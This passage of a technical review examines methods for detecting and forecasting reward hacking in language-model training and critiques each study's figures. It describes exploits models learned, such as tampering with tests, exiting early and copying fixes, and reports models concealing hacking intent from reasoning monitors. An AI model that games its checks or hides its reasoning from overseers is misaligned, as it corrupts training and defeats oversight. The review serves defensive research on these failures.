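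If 100 responses form one cluster at a distance of 0.5, the index is 50. If five of them move to a new cluster at a distance of 20, it rises to 95 × 0.5 + 5 × 20 = 147.5. Such a change might not be noticeable in the KL divergence. If the five responses share a feature found in 1% of the starting model's responses, raising that share to 5% requires a KL divergence of only about 0.04 nats.

A distant cluster is unusual but not necessarily bad, since a useful new skill could also produce one. The index also doubles if engineers test twice as many responses with the same distribution, so it has no natural threshold. Engineers would have to set one using earlier runs in which they knew whether hacking had occurred. If the reward model represents an exploit and a good answer in the same way, the index won't separate them.

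The survey describes two other internal signals. One is the sum of the absolute values of the activations in the language model's final layer. This sum falls well below its value in the starting model when the model ignores the prompt and relies on a template. The other signal comes from a separate network trained to recognise exploitation from the reward model's internal representations. The survey warns that any such signal may stop working if engineers also use it to steer training, because training then favours exploits that don't trigger it.

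### Evaluator Stress Tests

Another reply to the KL objection is to alter a response and score it again. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, make five copies with a different format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points, and five with different content in the same format. If s is the judge's score,

format effect = s(original) − average s(copies with a new format)

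content effect = s(original) − average s(copies with new content)

G = format effect / (format effect + content effect)

The test adds a tiny constant to the denominator of G to avoid division by zero. It flags a response as gaming the judge if G is above 0.6. If the format effect is 1.2 and the content effect is 0.3, G is 0.8, so the test raises an alarm.

Akter and colleagues say that G lies between 0 and 1, but in their own example of gaming, the format effect is 0.31 and the content effect is −0.12, which makes G about 1.6. If the content effect were −0.40, G would be negative and the test would raise no alarm, although the format still helps and the content still hurts. The test can also raise a false alarm when the content is changed by paraphrasing, one of their methods. A good paraphrase shouldn't lower the score, so the content effect may be near zero for an honest response, and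 then even a tiny format effect brings G close to 1.

They also prove that, under certain assumptions, an alarm guarantees a minimum gap between the judge's score and true quality. With a threshold of 0.6, and copies that only just meet the standard for preserving meaning, this minimum is 1.5 × content effect − 0.15. In the example of gaming above, the minimum is −0.33, so an alarm would not guarantee that the score exceeds true quality. The evidence for the method therefore has to come from its experiments.

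The full system combines the stress test with two other detectors. One tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings, and the other looks for invalid reasoning behind correct answers. Akter and colleagues tested the system on 1,200 human-labelled response pairs from four tasks and two judges. They report a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 78.6%, but these figures come from the best of the eight combinations of task and judge. The averages over all eight are about 72% and 76%.

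The paper also compares the system with simpler detectors. The system had an F1 score of 0.734, compared with 0.694 without the stress test, 0.652 for a method based on KL and 0.534 for one based only on length. So KL was useful here, and adding the stress test to the system's other two detectors raised the score by 0.04. Elsewhere the paper gives 0.734 and 0.534 as AUROCs, so it isn't clear which measure these two numbers are.

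The table gives recall, in per cent, for different ways of gaming the judge. Akter and colleagues wrote 150 examples of each of the last three, which don't depend on format, to find out where the stress test fails.

| Exploit | Stress test | Correlation with people | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on format | 76.4 | 48.2 | 79.1 |
| Confident false statements | 14.2 | 69.8 | 72.3 |
| Agreeing with the user | 11.7 | 67.1 | 70.8 |
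| Invented citations | 18.3 | 71.4 | 74.6 |

An invented citation earns the same unfair credit in a paragraph as in a bullet point, so changing the format reveals little.

In runs of ten checkpoints, the system raised its alarm a median of three checkpoints before human raters began to prefer a competing response more than half the time. This result came from the detector that compares the judge with human raters. With GPT-4 as the judge, the correlation between the two fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over the run, and the alarm came at the fourth checkpoint. Akter and colleagues say the system needs no new human labels after calibration, but this correlation can't be calculated without human ratings of the model's latest responses. The early warning therefore mostly supports collecting gold scores regularly rather than relying on automatic curves.

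### Dating the onset

Testing whether a detector is early requires a known onset. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created one by adding a known fault to the reward. A language model judged each response against a rubric, a list of criteria, and its score served as the clean reward. A second judge added 0.5 whenever a response had a particular superficial feature:

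proxy reward = clean reward + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

Wang, Hao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two datasets, one about following instructions and one about health. Each run used one of four features: a set of words, a tone of blessing, self-praise or a fixed format. Hacking occurred in six of the eight runs, and in those the proxy reward kept rising while the clean reward levelled off or fell.

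They date the onset from two measurements: the average gap between the proxy and clean rewards, and how often the feature appears in responses with a proxy reward of at least 0.99. They smooth both over five steps and find the first step at which both pass their thresholds. They repeat this for twelve pairs of thresholds and take the most common step as the onset, with the earliest and latest steps as its range.

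The detectors received records such as the prompts and responses, and most also received the proxy rewards, but none received the clean rewards. Wang, Hao and colleagues' detector is a language-model agent that compares early and late responses, proposes a shortcut, measures it with short programs and then narrows down when the shortcut began. The other two columns show a general coding agent based on Claude Opus and a fixed monitor that reads three responses, with their reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

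| Data and rewarded feature | Onset (range) | Specialised agent | Coding agent | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 470 | 332 |
| Instructions, words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 151 | 169 |
| Instructions, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 121 | 283 |
| Health, words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 110 | Missed |
| Health, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 90 | Missed |
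| Health, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 450 | Missed |

The specialised agent was off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the format run, where the shortcut spread gradually. The agent's answer for that run was 82 steps after the reference onset but still inside the range.

The fixed monitor's small samples may explain some of its errors. If 15% of the responses at a step use a shortcut, a random sample of three will include no examples of it 61% of the time. Giving the monitor the proxy rewards did not help. It still missed three runs, and its total error on the other three rose from 217 steps to 300.

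Comparing only the first and last checkpoints could show that a model had begun to praise itself, but not whether this began at step 50 or step 450. Saved responses from the steps between can narrow the interval. If a shortcut appeared during 500 steps of training and never disappeared again, checking the middle of the remaining interval five times would place its onset within about 16 steps. This is a clear advantage of a training history over the finished model, and it could help engineers choose a checkpoint to restore. But the agent used the whole log after the run had ended, so the experiment did not test whether it could have warned them in time. All six runs contained a hack, so the results don't give a false-alarm rate either.

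The onset of hacking also depended on how often the feature appeared in good responses early in training. Wang, Hao and colleagues compared the odds of finding the feature in successful and unsuccessful responses over the first 60 steps. In the two self-praise runs, the odds were a little over half as high in successful responses as in unsuccessful ones, and hacking began after step 450. In the three runs where hacking began before step 120, the odds were about equal. The researchers suggest that when a shortcut often occurs in good responses, training reinforces both together. An engineer could calculate these odds early in a run, but only for a shortcut they already suspect and can recognise.

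### Auditing rollouts during training

Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, reads the rollouts themselves. Its MiMo-V2.6 models learn partly by repairing software, and the reward depends on whether the repaired program passes its tests. In one rollout, a model that had to fix a bug in an old version of pytest, a testing tool, installed a newer version and looked for the fix in that version's source code. A copied fix can pass the tests as well as an original one, so the reward doesn't reveal the copying, but the record of the model's actions does.

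Xiaomi tries to remove opportunities for reward hacking before training. It deletes files that reveal the solution, restricts network access, and has a separate agent search for exploits until it can't find any more. Because the model may still discover new ones, Xiaomi also audits rollouts regularly during training. It uses what it finds to close loopholes in the training environments, and its grader gives confirmed hacks zero reward.

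There are too many rollouts for people to review them all. Each training step uses 1,568 prompts with 16 responses each, or about 25,000 responses, which average roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens. Reading 1% of one step's responses would mean reading about 30 million tokens. If one response in a thousand contained a hack, a random sample of that size would have a 22% chance of including at least one. Ten such samples from different steps would raise the chance to 92%, but the auditor would still have to recognise the hack.

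Setting the reward to zero trains the model on the grader's verdict, which can encourage it to hide its hacks. Wang and colleagues' survey cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's reasoning for signs of reward hacking. When the monitor was included in training, models kept hacking but learned not to reveal their intentions in their reasoning. Closing the loophole avoids this problem because it removes the opportunity to hack instead of penalising only the hacks that the grader recognises.

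## Can reward hacking be forecast before it is visible?

Xiaomi's audits can find a hack only after it appears in some rollouts, and by then training may already be reinforcing it. In the coding experiment by Beigi and colleagues, hacking rose to about 65% of responses over roughly the last sixty steps. An earlier warning needs a signal that changes before the behaviour does. Three studies from 2026 each propose a different signal: a model's answers to questions about cheating solutions, estimates of how likely it is to use exploits that are still too rare to observe, and simulations based on earlier runs.

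### Asking every checkpoint about the same solutions

Beigi and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model against an incomplete test suite. The model could cheat by returning an object that compares equal to everything, ending the program early so that it appeared to succeed, or adding a configuration file that interferes with the tests.

Before the model used these exploits regularly, it might already have been able to explain them. Beigi and colleagues call this ability PRIME, after the title of their paper. To measure it, they collected solutions that pass at least 80% of the incomplete tests but under 10% of the complete ones, and asked each checkpoint three questions about every solution:

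1. Does it correctly solve the task?
2. Would a limited test suite accept it?
3. Is there a concrete way in which it could pass the tests despite failing the task?

The model sees the problem and the solution, but no test results. Two language-model judges score each answer from 0 to 5, and

PRIME score = share of the solutions for which all three answers score at least 4

The solutions are fixed, so a rising score reflects a change in the model rather than in what it writes. The judges agreed with each other on 94% of the labels and with people on 92% of the audited examples. They score the model's answer about whether a solution is correct on clarity and specificity, not accuracy, so a confident "yes" about a cheating solution could get full marks. But the model can't reach a high PRIME score this way, because it must also describe how the solution gets past the tests.

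The scores for the three questions passed 0.25 at about steps 27, 47 and 103, in the order listed. The combined PRIME score passed 0.35 near step 124. Beigi and colleagues define sustained hacking as a hacking rate of at least 25% at two evaluations in a row. It began near step 164, about 40 steps after the combined score passed 0.35.

Beigi and colleagues call the 0.35 threshold descriptive, and their forecast curves imply different lead times for different scores. Sustained hacking began within about 20 steps of a score of 0.55, but more than 60 steps after a score of 0.15. The 40-step lead time also comes from curves averaged over runs, so it doesn't show how much lead time varied between runs.

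An engineer could just count the hacks, so the score is useful only if it improves a forecast based on the current hacking rate. Beigi and colleagues tested this on 200 checkpoints from before the onset. The table gives the hacking rate 20 steps later.

| PRIME score now | Hacking now under 5% | Hacking in between | Hacking now 15% to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Middle | 18% | 31% | 48% |
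| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

Checkpoints that had a high score but rarely hacked went on to hack more than checkpoints that had a low score but already hacked often. Twenty steps later, the hacking rate was 37% in the first group and 25% in the second. Ranking the two groups by their initial hacking rate alone would have put them in the wrong order.

The table leaves some doubt about how much the score contributes. Neighbouring checkpoints of one run are similar, so 200 checkpoints carry much less information than 200 runs would. Both the score and the hacking rate rise with time, and the table doesn't compare checkpoints from the same step. Because every checkpoint came before an onset of hacking, the table also can't show how often a high score appears in a run that never starts to hack.

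Reading the model's ordinary reasoning would have revealed less. In 32.7% of the cases where the model could explain an exploit when asked, the reasoning it wrote while solving problems contained no trace of the exploit. At step 40 of training, the model defended 82% of the cheating solutions as correct in its reasoning. By step 200, it defended 14% and acknowledged in 74% of cases that the output was wrong.

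### A false alarm or a retained ability?

At about step 180, when the PRIME score was 0.74 and 40% of responses were hacks, Beigi and colleagues copied the model several times and continued training each copy with a different reward.

| Reward after step 180 | Hacking afterwards | Final PRIME score |
|---|---|---|
| Same incomplete tests | Rose to about 65% | 0.78 |
| Complete tests (gold reward) | Fell to 3% | 0.71 |
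| Random numbers | 4% to 7% | About 0.15 |

Under the gold reward, hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, while the score stayed near 0.73. The high score was a false alarm as a forecast of what the model would do under its current reward. Based on the earlier table, a checkpoint with such a high score and so little hacking would be expected to hack in over a third of its responses 20 steps later.

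The score may still have correctly measured what the model could do. After 80 steps of gold reward, Beigi and colleagues switched one copy of the model back to the incomplete tests. Sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 steps to appear in the original run. The gold reward had stopped the model from using the exploits without removing its ability to use them.

Which description matters depends on the decision. Engineers can't use the score to check whether they have closed a loophole, because it hardly changes when they do. But if the model will later train on other tasks whose tests may also be faulty, a high score is a reason to check those tests first.

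The fast return of hacking is weaker evidence for the score than it seems, because the model was still hacking in 3% of its responses when the faulty tests came back. With groups of 16 responses, for example, about 39% of groups would contain at least one hack, so training could begin reinforcing hacks immediately. The copy trained on random rewards had a similar rate of hack-like responses but a much lower PRIME score. If hacking took much longer to return in that copy, the score would be measuring something that the hacking rate misses, but Beigi and colleagues don't report this test.

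They do have evidence that the score can anticipate a particular exploit. In three more copies, they blocked two of the exploits and left one open, which then made up 85% to 91% of all hacks. The model's ability to explain that exploit increased 12 to 17 steps before its use of the exploit did.

A model that can explain an exploit won't necessarily use it. An instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters finished with a higher score than the 14-billion-parameter model (0.82 against 0.78) but hacked less (48% against 65%). A good code reviewer could answer all three questions perfectly and never cheat. A low score doesn't prove safety either, because a model can find a rewarded behaviour by chance without being able to explain it.

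Beigi and colleagues also looked for the ability in the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. For each of the three questions, they found a direction in the activations that separated high-scoring answers from low-scoring ones. Removing all three directions lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points and barely changed coding accuracy on problems without an evaluator (from 0.61 to 0.59), which suggests that the ability contributes to hacking. But ordinary failures also rose, so they don't present the removal as a remedy. The signals in the activations appeared four to seven steps before those in the answers, but the researchers derived the directions from the checkpoint at step 200, well after hacking had taken hold. Engineers monitoring a new kind of run would not have these directions early enough.

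### Estimating exploits too rare to observe

The PRIME score measures an ability, but engineers also want to know how likely the model is to use it. They can measure this directly by sampling responses, but if one response in 25,000 contains an exploit, they may need tens of thousands to see one. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to estimate such probabilities from far fewer samples with a method it calls reasoning interpolation.

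The method uses importance sampling. Instead of waiting for the model to begin reasoning about an exploit, an engineer takes the opening words, or prefix, from another source that writes such reasoning often. The model under study then completes the response. Since the prefix was more likely to appear than it would normally be, each result gets a weight that corrects for this:

estimated exploit rate = average of [E × p(prefix) / q(prefix)]

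E is 1 if the completed response contains an exploit and 0 otherwise. The prefix has probability p under the model being studied and q under the other source.

Suppose the model begins 1 in 10,000 responses with an exploit-related prefix and then exploits the test 40% of the time, so its exploit rate through this route is 0.004%. If the other source writes the prefix half the time, about 50 of 100 samples will contain it, and about 20 will end in an exploit. Each exploit has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 20 × 0.0002 / 100, or 0.004%, which matches the true rate.

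The estimate can be far too low if the model has another route to the exploit. Suppose the model also uses an innocent-looking prefix in 10% of its responses, and 1% of those end in an exploit by accident. This adds 0.1 percentage points to the true rate. If the other source produces that prefix only once in a million times, 100 samples will almost certainly miss it, and the estimate will stay at 0.004% when the true rate is 0.104%.

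A good source therefore has to produce exploits often while writing prefixes that the model itself might plausibly write. EleutherAI builds one, the donor model, from the model under study:

1. Train a copy of the model on coding questions followed directly by exploits, with no reasoning in between.
2. Let this copy reason before it answers. Its reasoning now tends to lead to exploits, but because training never touched the reasoning directly, it should still resemble the original model's.
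3. Use the first few words of that reasoning as prefixes for the model under study.

EleutherAI tested the method on GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight language model, using coding problems whose checkers each had one known flaw that the prompts hinted at. At the first checkpoint, 100-word prefixes from the donor led to exploits in 18.6% of attempts, compared with 3.8% for prefixes from a different model family and 0.9% for prefixes that Claude wrote on request. The studied model also assigned much higher probability to the donor's prefixes than to either alternative.

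Even so, the estimated rates were poor. EleutherAI checked them against up to 64 ordinary attempts at each problem.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

The estimate was about 100,000 times too low at the first checkpoint and 60 times too low at the sixth. EleutherAI describes the later estimates as converging with the measured rates, but two of the estimates in the table exceed 100%, which is impossible for a probability. The method therefore can't establish that a run is unlikely to produce hacks.

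The early exploits help explain the error. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the successful exploits came from reasoning that contained no words such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass", compared with 16.7% at checkpoint 44. Many early exploits looked like accidents, in which ordinary reasoning happened to produce code that got past the checker. The donor's prefixes begin with deliberate exploitation, so they miss exploits that arise this way, as in the example above.

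### A perfect AUROC on sixteen cases

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. For each kind of exploit, EleutherAI fitted a line to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether the exploit rate would pass 10% before training ended. There were six positive cases and ten negative ones.

| Source of the signal | AUROC, two checkpoints | AUROC, three checkpoints |
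|---|---|---|
| Donor built from the same model | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Donor from another model family | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Prefixes written by Claude | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Probability of example exploits, without reasoning | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The slope ranked all sixty pairs of a positive and a negative case correctly, but EleutherAI warns that this was an easy test. Only two of the ten negative cases came from the model trained on exploits. The other eight came from control training on unrelated data, so 48 of the sixty pairs compared a model that was learning to exploit with one that wasn't. A detector that separated these two kinds of training, but ranked exploits within the same model at random, would still score (48 + 6) / 60, or 0.90, on average.

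The training method also made forecasting easier. EleutherAI used supervised fine-tuning to train the model to imitate examples of exploits, which it says gave a much more predictable learning curve. In reinforcement learning, the model has to discover an exploit before training can reinforce it, so the exploit's probability may stay flat for a long time and then jump.

The tested exploits also may not have been new to the model. EleutherAI's report states that the model was trained on one set of exploit types and tested on others, but the report's training details list the test problems as the training data. If the training details are right, the model was trained on the exploits that the method was meant to forecast.

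The results don't compare the method with the simplest alternative, which is the slope of the measured exploit rate. That rate rose tenfold between checkpoints 1 and 6, so it might have given the same warning for the more common exploits. The strongest evidence for the method comes from four kinds of exploit that ordinary sampling never found before checkpoint 25. Their measured rate was zero at the first three checkpoints, while the method's estimates were already above their starting value, though they moved erratically. But building the donor requires working examples of each exploit, so engineers need to know what they are looking for even in these four cases.

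### Simulating a run before it starts

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to forecast the onset of reward hacking before training begins. They use the histories of completed runs to learn how hacking spreads, then simulate a run with a different starting model, prompt order, learning rate or number of responses per prompt.

Deng and colleagues found that models with a higher initial hacking rate did not reliably reach the onset sooner, and could take longer. The same starting model also reached the onset at very different times under different recipes. One part of the recipe that can matter is the number of responses per prompt. If a model hacks once in 1,000 responses, a group of 16 has a 1.6% chance of containing a hack for training to reinforce, and a group of 64 has a 6.2% chance.

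SimHack doesn't simulate the model's weights. Its state is a short list for every training prompt, with the probabilities that a response will be correct, a hack or something else. The simulation has four stages:

1. Fit the update rule to the reference runs, so that its predicted probabilities match the behaviour recorded at each step.
2. Sample responses from the new starting model to estimate its initial probabilities.
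3. At each simulated step, take the prompts that the recipe would use, draw random outcomes from their current probabilities, and update the probabilities for all prompts.
4. Repeat the whole simulation 100 times to get a distribution of onsets.

The update works on logarithms of ratios. For hacking on one prompt,

ln(hack probability / other probability) = initial value + offset

new offset = offset + r × (a × offset + b)

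Here r scales with the learning rate. The value a determines whether earlier changes grow or fade, and b adds a new change. Both depend on the outcomes in the latest batch, and outcomes with above-average reward for their prompt push in the opposite direction from below-average ones. The fitted rule also describes how strongly each prompt affects every other, so a successful hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on a problem that wasn't in the batch. The full version smooths these changes over several steps, and a similar equation tracks correct answers.

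Take a prompt with a 30% chance of a correct response, 2% of a hack and 68% of something else. If the offset for hacking grows while the one for correct answers stays at zero, the probability of a hack changes as follows:

| Offset | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a hack | 2% | 5% | 13% | 29% | 53% |

Equal steps in the offset barely affect the behaviour at first, then change it quickly. Hacking can therefore seem to appear suddenly even when the offset is changing steadily.

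### How accurate were the simulations?

Deng and colleagues define the onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses are hacks. They fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the onset for a related 4-billion-parameter model under eight training recipes. They trained the larger model ten times with each recipe to measure the actual onsets. As a baseline, they used five of these ten runs to predict the other five, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

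| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Loss for the early onsets (20th percentile) | 0.079 | 0.083 |

The simulation beat real runs of the same recipe mainly because onsets vary a lot between repeated runs, which makes the median of five unreliable. The splits also put the baseline at a disadvantage. If the five test runs happen to be the slow ones, the other five must be the fast ones, so the two halves tend to miss in opposite directions. If Deng and colleagues had used averages instead of medians, the average of all ten runs would have had about half the baseline's error, or roughly 12%. SimHack's 11.3% is about as good as that, even though it never trained the larger model.

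Both methods had an error of exactly zero on one of the eight recipes, which used a lower learning rate. Deng and colleagues record the last step as the onset when a run never reaches it, and this recipe's runs probably seldom or never did. Without this recipe, the average error would be 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the baseline. SimHack did better than the baseline on six of the other seven. The two methods were nearly equal for early onsets, which matter most to someone choosing a safe length for a run.

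Deng and colleagues then used SimHack to choose the order of the training prompts. They designed a set of orders by hand, picked the four with the best simulated results, and trained with them. The onset of hacking came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders, and accuracy before the onset was slightly higher. One of the standard orders put the problems most prone to hacking first, which makes their average easier to beat. Still, across all eight orders, the simulated and real onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, led to an earlier onset than many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that this leaves the hard problems until late in training, when correct answers are too rare to compete with hacks.

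The evidence covers two loopholes. In one, the model could write the test function that the grader ran. In the other, it could hard-code the answers to the examples in the prompt. The accuracy figures come only from the first loophole. Both models tested are small and from the same family, and the reference runs used the same pool of problems as the runs that SimHack predicted. Because the rule learns how particular prompts influence each other, it can't be applied directly to new prompts. Engineers also need to recognise hacks in the reference runs, so SimHack can forecast how a known exploit will spread, but not the discovery of a new one.

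The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU hours, compared with about 49 for one run of the larger model, so forecasting could take fewer GPU hours than training the larger model once there are three candidate recipes to test. These figures leave out the compute used to estimate the initial probabilities. Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 responses for each of 992 problems, about a million in all, or roughly as many as 20 of their training runs for the larger model generate. They need to do this only once for each starting model.

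### Detectors that read one checkpoint or response

Several other detectors look for hacks that have already occurred, including ones that don't show in the model's written reasoning. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, assume that a hack usually takes less effort than solving the task. Their test, TRACE, cuts off the model's reasoning at several points, forces the model to answer at each one, and records the average reward. The score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning kept.

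Suppose a maths problem's number is also its answer. If the model uses this clue, its average rewards after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its reasoning might be 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1 and 1. If it solves the problem honestly, they might be 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. The means of these two sets, 0.92 and 0.36, approximate the areas under the reward curves, which TRACE uses as scores. TRACE flags a response if its score is above the average for the model before reinforcement learning.

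In the experiments, the score rose once a model started to hack and stayed low in a model trained without the loophole. Response length and KL divergence changed similarly in both models. In maths with leaked answers, TRACE reached an F1 score near 1.0 during training, while a 72-billion-parameter language model that read the reasoning levelled off near 0.7. In coding, TRACE had an F1 score of about 0.6, compared with under 0.1 for a 32-billion-parameter reader.

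Wang, Joshi and colleagues planted all of these loopholes themselves, and they expect real ones to be subtler. If the starting model already uses a clue in its prompts, the threshold will be too high. The test also works poorly on multiple-choice questions, because a model can guess the answers without much reasoning.

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, examine how a response would change the model if the model trained on it. Their method, GRIFT, works on all the responses from one checkpoint:

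1. Choose the five layers that change the model's internal representation the most, and attach a small set of extra weights to each.
2. For each response, calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to these extra weights.
3. Compress the gradient to 1,024 numbers and scale it to a fixed length. This is the response's fingerprint.
4. Sort the fingerprints into two clusters.
5. Have a strong language model read the 16 responses nearest the centre of each cluster, and label the cluster with more apparent hacks as the hacking one.

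The clusters mix honest and hacking responses. At one checkpoint in the coding experiment, the judge classed all 16 responses from the "non-hacking" cluster as honest. A stricter test replaced the leaked solution with a wrong one to see whether the model still succeeded. It found that only 55% of that cluster was honest, compared with 9% of the other, so the judge had still given the "non-hacking" label to the more honest cluster.

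Detection worsened once more than 90% of responses were hacks, because the clustering method prefers groups of similar size. The same preference could also worsen detection when hacks are very rare, when an early warning would be most valuable. The reported running time, 2.8 minutes per response, would also limit how many rollouts engineers could check.

Another approach trains a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. In a small 2026 experiment, a model with half a billion parameters learned to copy a wrong answer from its prompt because a faulty checker accepted it. A probe detected these hacks with an AUROC of 0.998, but comparing the model's answer with the number in the prompt caught every one. Before the model started writing, the probe's AUROC was only 0.565, so it gave almost no advance warning. When the checker also required several lines of working,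 the model solved the problems honestly, and the disguised hack that might have justified a probe never became established. The experiment used a single toy task with one run per condition, but it shows why a detector based on activations should have to outperform a simple check of the output.

### Which of these methods have competed directly?

The only direct comparison among these methods is between detectors of existing hacks. Wang, Pham and colleagues ran three detectors on the same responses at successive checkpoints: GRIFT, TRACE and a language model that reads the reasoning. The table gives approximate F1 scores.

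| Task | GRIFT | TRACE | Reading the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic questions | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Coding | 80% | 60% | 10% |

On maths problems, GRIFT also did better at the early checkpoints, where TRACE reached at most 53% and the reader 43%. The comparison somewhat favoured GRIFT, because a strong judge labelled its clusters while the other two methods received no labelled examples. The readers were open models with 72 and 32 billion parameters, and a more capable one might have scored closer to GRIFT. On the logic questions, GPT-5 labelled which responses were hacks, so the scores depend on its judgement.

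Nobody has run PRIME, reasoning interpolation and SimHack on the same training runs, or tested any of them against GRIFT or TRACE. The published results for the first three can't be compared directly because the studies forecast different events: sustained hacking in 25% of responses, any exploit rate above 10%, and hacking in half of all responses. The methods also need different information.

| Method | What it reads | When it could warn | What engineers must already have |
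|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME | Answers from the current checkpoint | Before hacking is common | A collection of known hacks |
| Reasoning interpolation | The trend over a few checkpoints | Before ordinary samples contain the exploit | Working examples of the exploit |
| SimHack | Histories of other runs | Before training starts | Labelled hacks from runs on the same prompts |
| TRACE | One response, compared with the starting model's average | After a hack occurs | The training reward |
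| GRIFT | Many responses from one checkpoint | After hacks occur | A judge for 32 responses |
| Linear probe | Activations during one response | After a hack begins | Labelled hacks |

PRIME can make a forecast from a single checkpoint, without a training history. Beigi and colleagues used training history to find that its score rises before hacking does, but they didn't test whether the score's recent rise predicts anything beyond its current value. Reasoning interpolation relies much more on history, because its estimates are too inaccurate to interpret one at a time. SimHack relies entirely on the histories of other runs. It makes its whole forecast before the real run and doesn't revise it, although the first few dozen steps of that run would show whether hacking was spreading faster or more slowly than the simulation predicted.

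## How can these detectors be tested fairly?

PRIME, reasoning interpolation and SimHack have no common test, and comparing detectors of different failures is even harder. An engineer rarely knows in advance how a run will go wrong, so would prefer one detector that covers memorised labels, shortcuts, mode collapse and reward hacking.

### Does a detector for one failure work on another?

Networks usually learn wrong labels late and shortcuts early, so a detector that flags late learning tends to rank shortcut examples as less suspicious than ordinary ones. Suppose a network learns 300 photographs early because of a shortcut, then 600 ordinary ones, and finally 100 with wrong labels. If the detector scores photographs by how late they are learned, its AUROC against the ordinary photographs is 1 for the wrong labels and 0 for the shortcut. Counting both groups as failures gives an AUROC of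 0.25. Reversing the score would raise this to 0.75, but the photographs with wrong labels would all rank last.

Tests are also harder to interpret when failures occur together. The slide-writing agent exploited its reward and narrowed its behaviour at the same time, so a detector of narrowing would have seemed to detect reward hacking. If every hacking run in a test also narrows, researchers can't tell which failure the detector responds to. They need runs with hacking alone, narrowing alone, both, and neither.

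*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) separates some failures by the direction in which two scores move. The study trained small language models, about the size of GPT-2, against a learned reward, then compared each model's responses to the same prompt at successive checkpoints. Two larger language models rated each response's helpfulness from 1 to 10.

| Class | Training reward | Main judge's score |
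|---|---|---|
| Stable alignment | Rises | Rises |
| Reward hacking | Rises | Falls |
| Optimisation collapse | Falls | Falls |
| Proxy under-alignment | Falls | Rises |
| Conservative stagnation | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Another label, evaluator gaming, marks cases where the two judges' scores move in opposite directions. In one example of reward hacking, a model that had recommended real tax software began to recommend "UberTax" and "LyftTax". Its reward rose from −0.375 to −0.198, while the judges' scores fell from 6 and 7 to 2 and 4.

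In this scheme, "collapse" means that both scores fall, not that the outputs lose variety. A model that drifted towards one well-liked answer for every prompt could count as stably aligned. Abahana recorded the variety of words in the responses, but the classes don't depend on it.

The labels may also be very noisy. In the most aggressive training setting, both scores moved in 120 of the 256 comparisons. Of these, 37 counted as reward hacking, 26 as stable alignment, 27 as collapse and 30 as under-alignment. If the two scores had moved at random and independently, each class would have had about 30, and differences this small could easily be due to chance. The judges scored each response only once, and almost any change counted as a rise or fall. When Abahana required a change of at least 0.2, the number of hacks across all settings fell from 127 to 86.

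Naik and colleagues ran a much larger test, on 23,788 image classifiers. They used six domains, pairing each of three network designs with each of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). A run failed if its loss diverged or its final accuracy fell below a minimum they had set before generating any data. For the ResNet-18 network, the minimum was 45% on CIFAR-10 and 80% on Fashion-MNIST. After five epochs, they could predict failure on held-out settings with an AUROC between 0.991 and 0.999.

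Most of this accuracy came from information that engineers already have. A predictor that uses only the loss and accuracy curves is a more demanding baseline than guessing the most common outcome, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. Adding measurements of the gradients and weights to those curves raised the AUROC by 0.002 to 0.021, depending on the domain and the task. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adding the run's four training settings to the curves reduced the average error in predicted final accuracy from about 7.5 percentage points to 4.0.

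Naik and colleagues also tested predictors from each domain on the other five, but they report these results only for predicting final accuracy, not failure. The AUROC for picking the better half of the runs ranged from 0.716 to 0.992. The lowest score came from a predictor trained on ResNet-18 and tested on a simpler type of network on the same dataset. A predictor trained on that simpler network scored 0.998. When a ResNet-18 predictor trained on CIFAR-10 was tested on Fashion-MNIST, its predictions of final accuracy were off by 31.3 points on average, compared with 3.8 for one trained on Fashion-MNIST, but it still picked the better half with an AUROC of 0.922. A predictor may therefore rank runs well on a new dataset even if a cut-off set on the old one no longer works.

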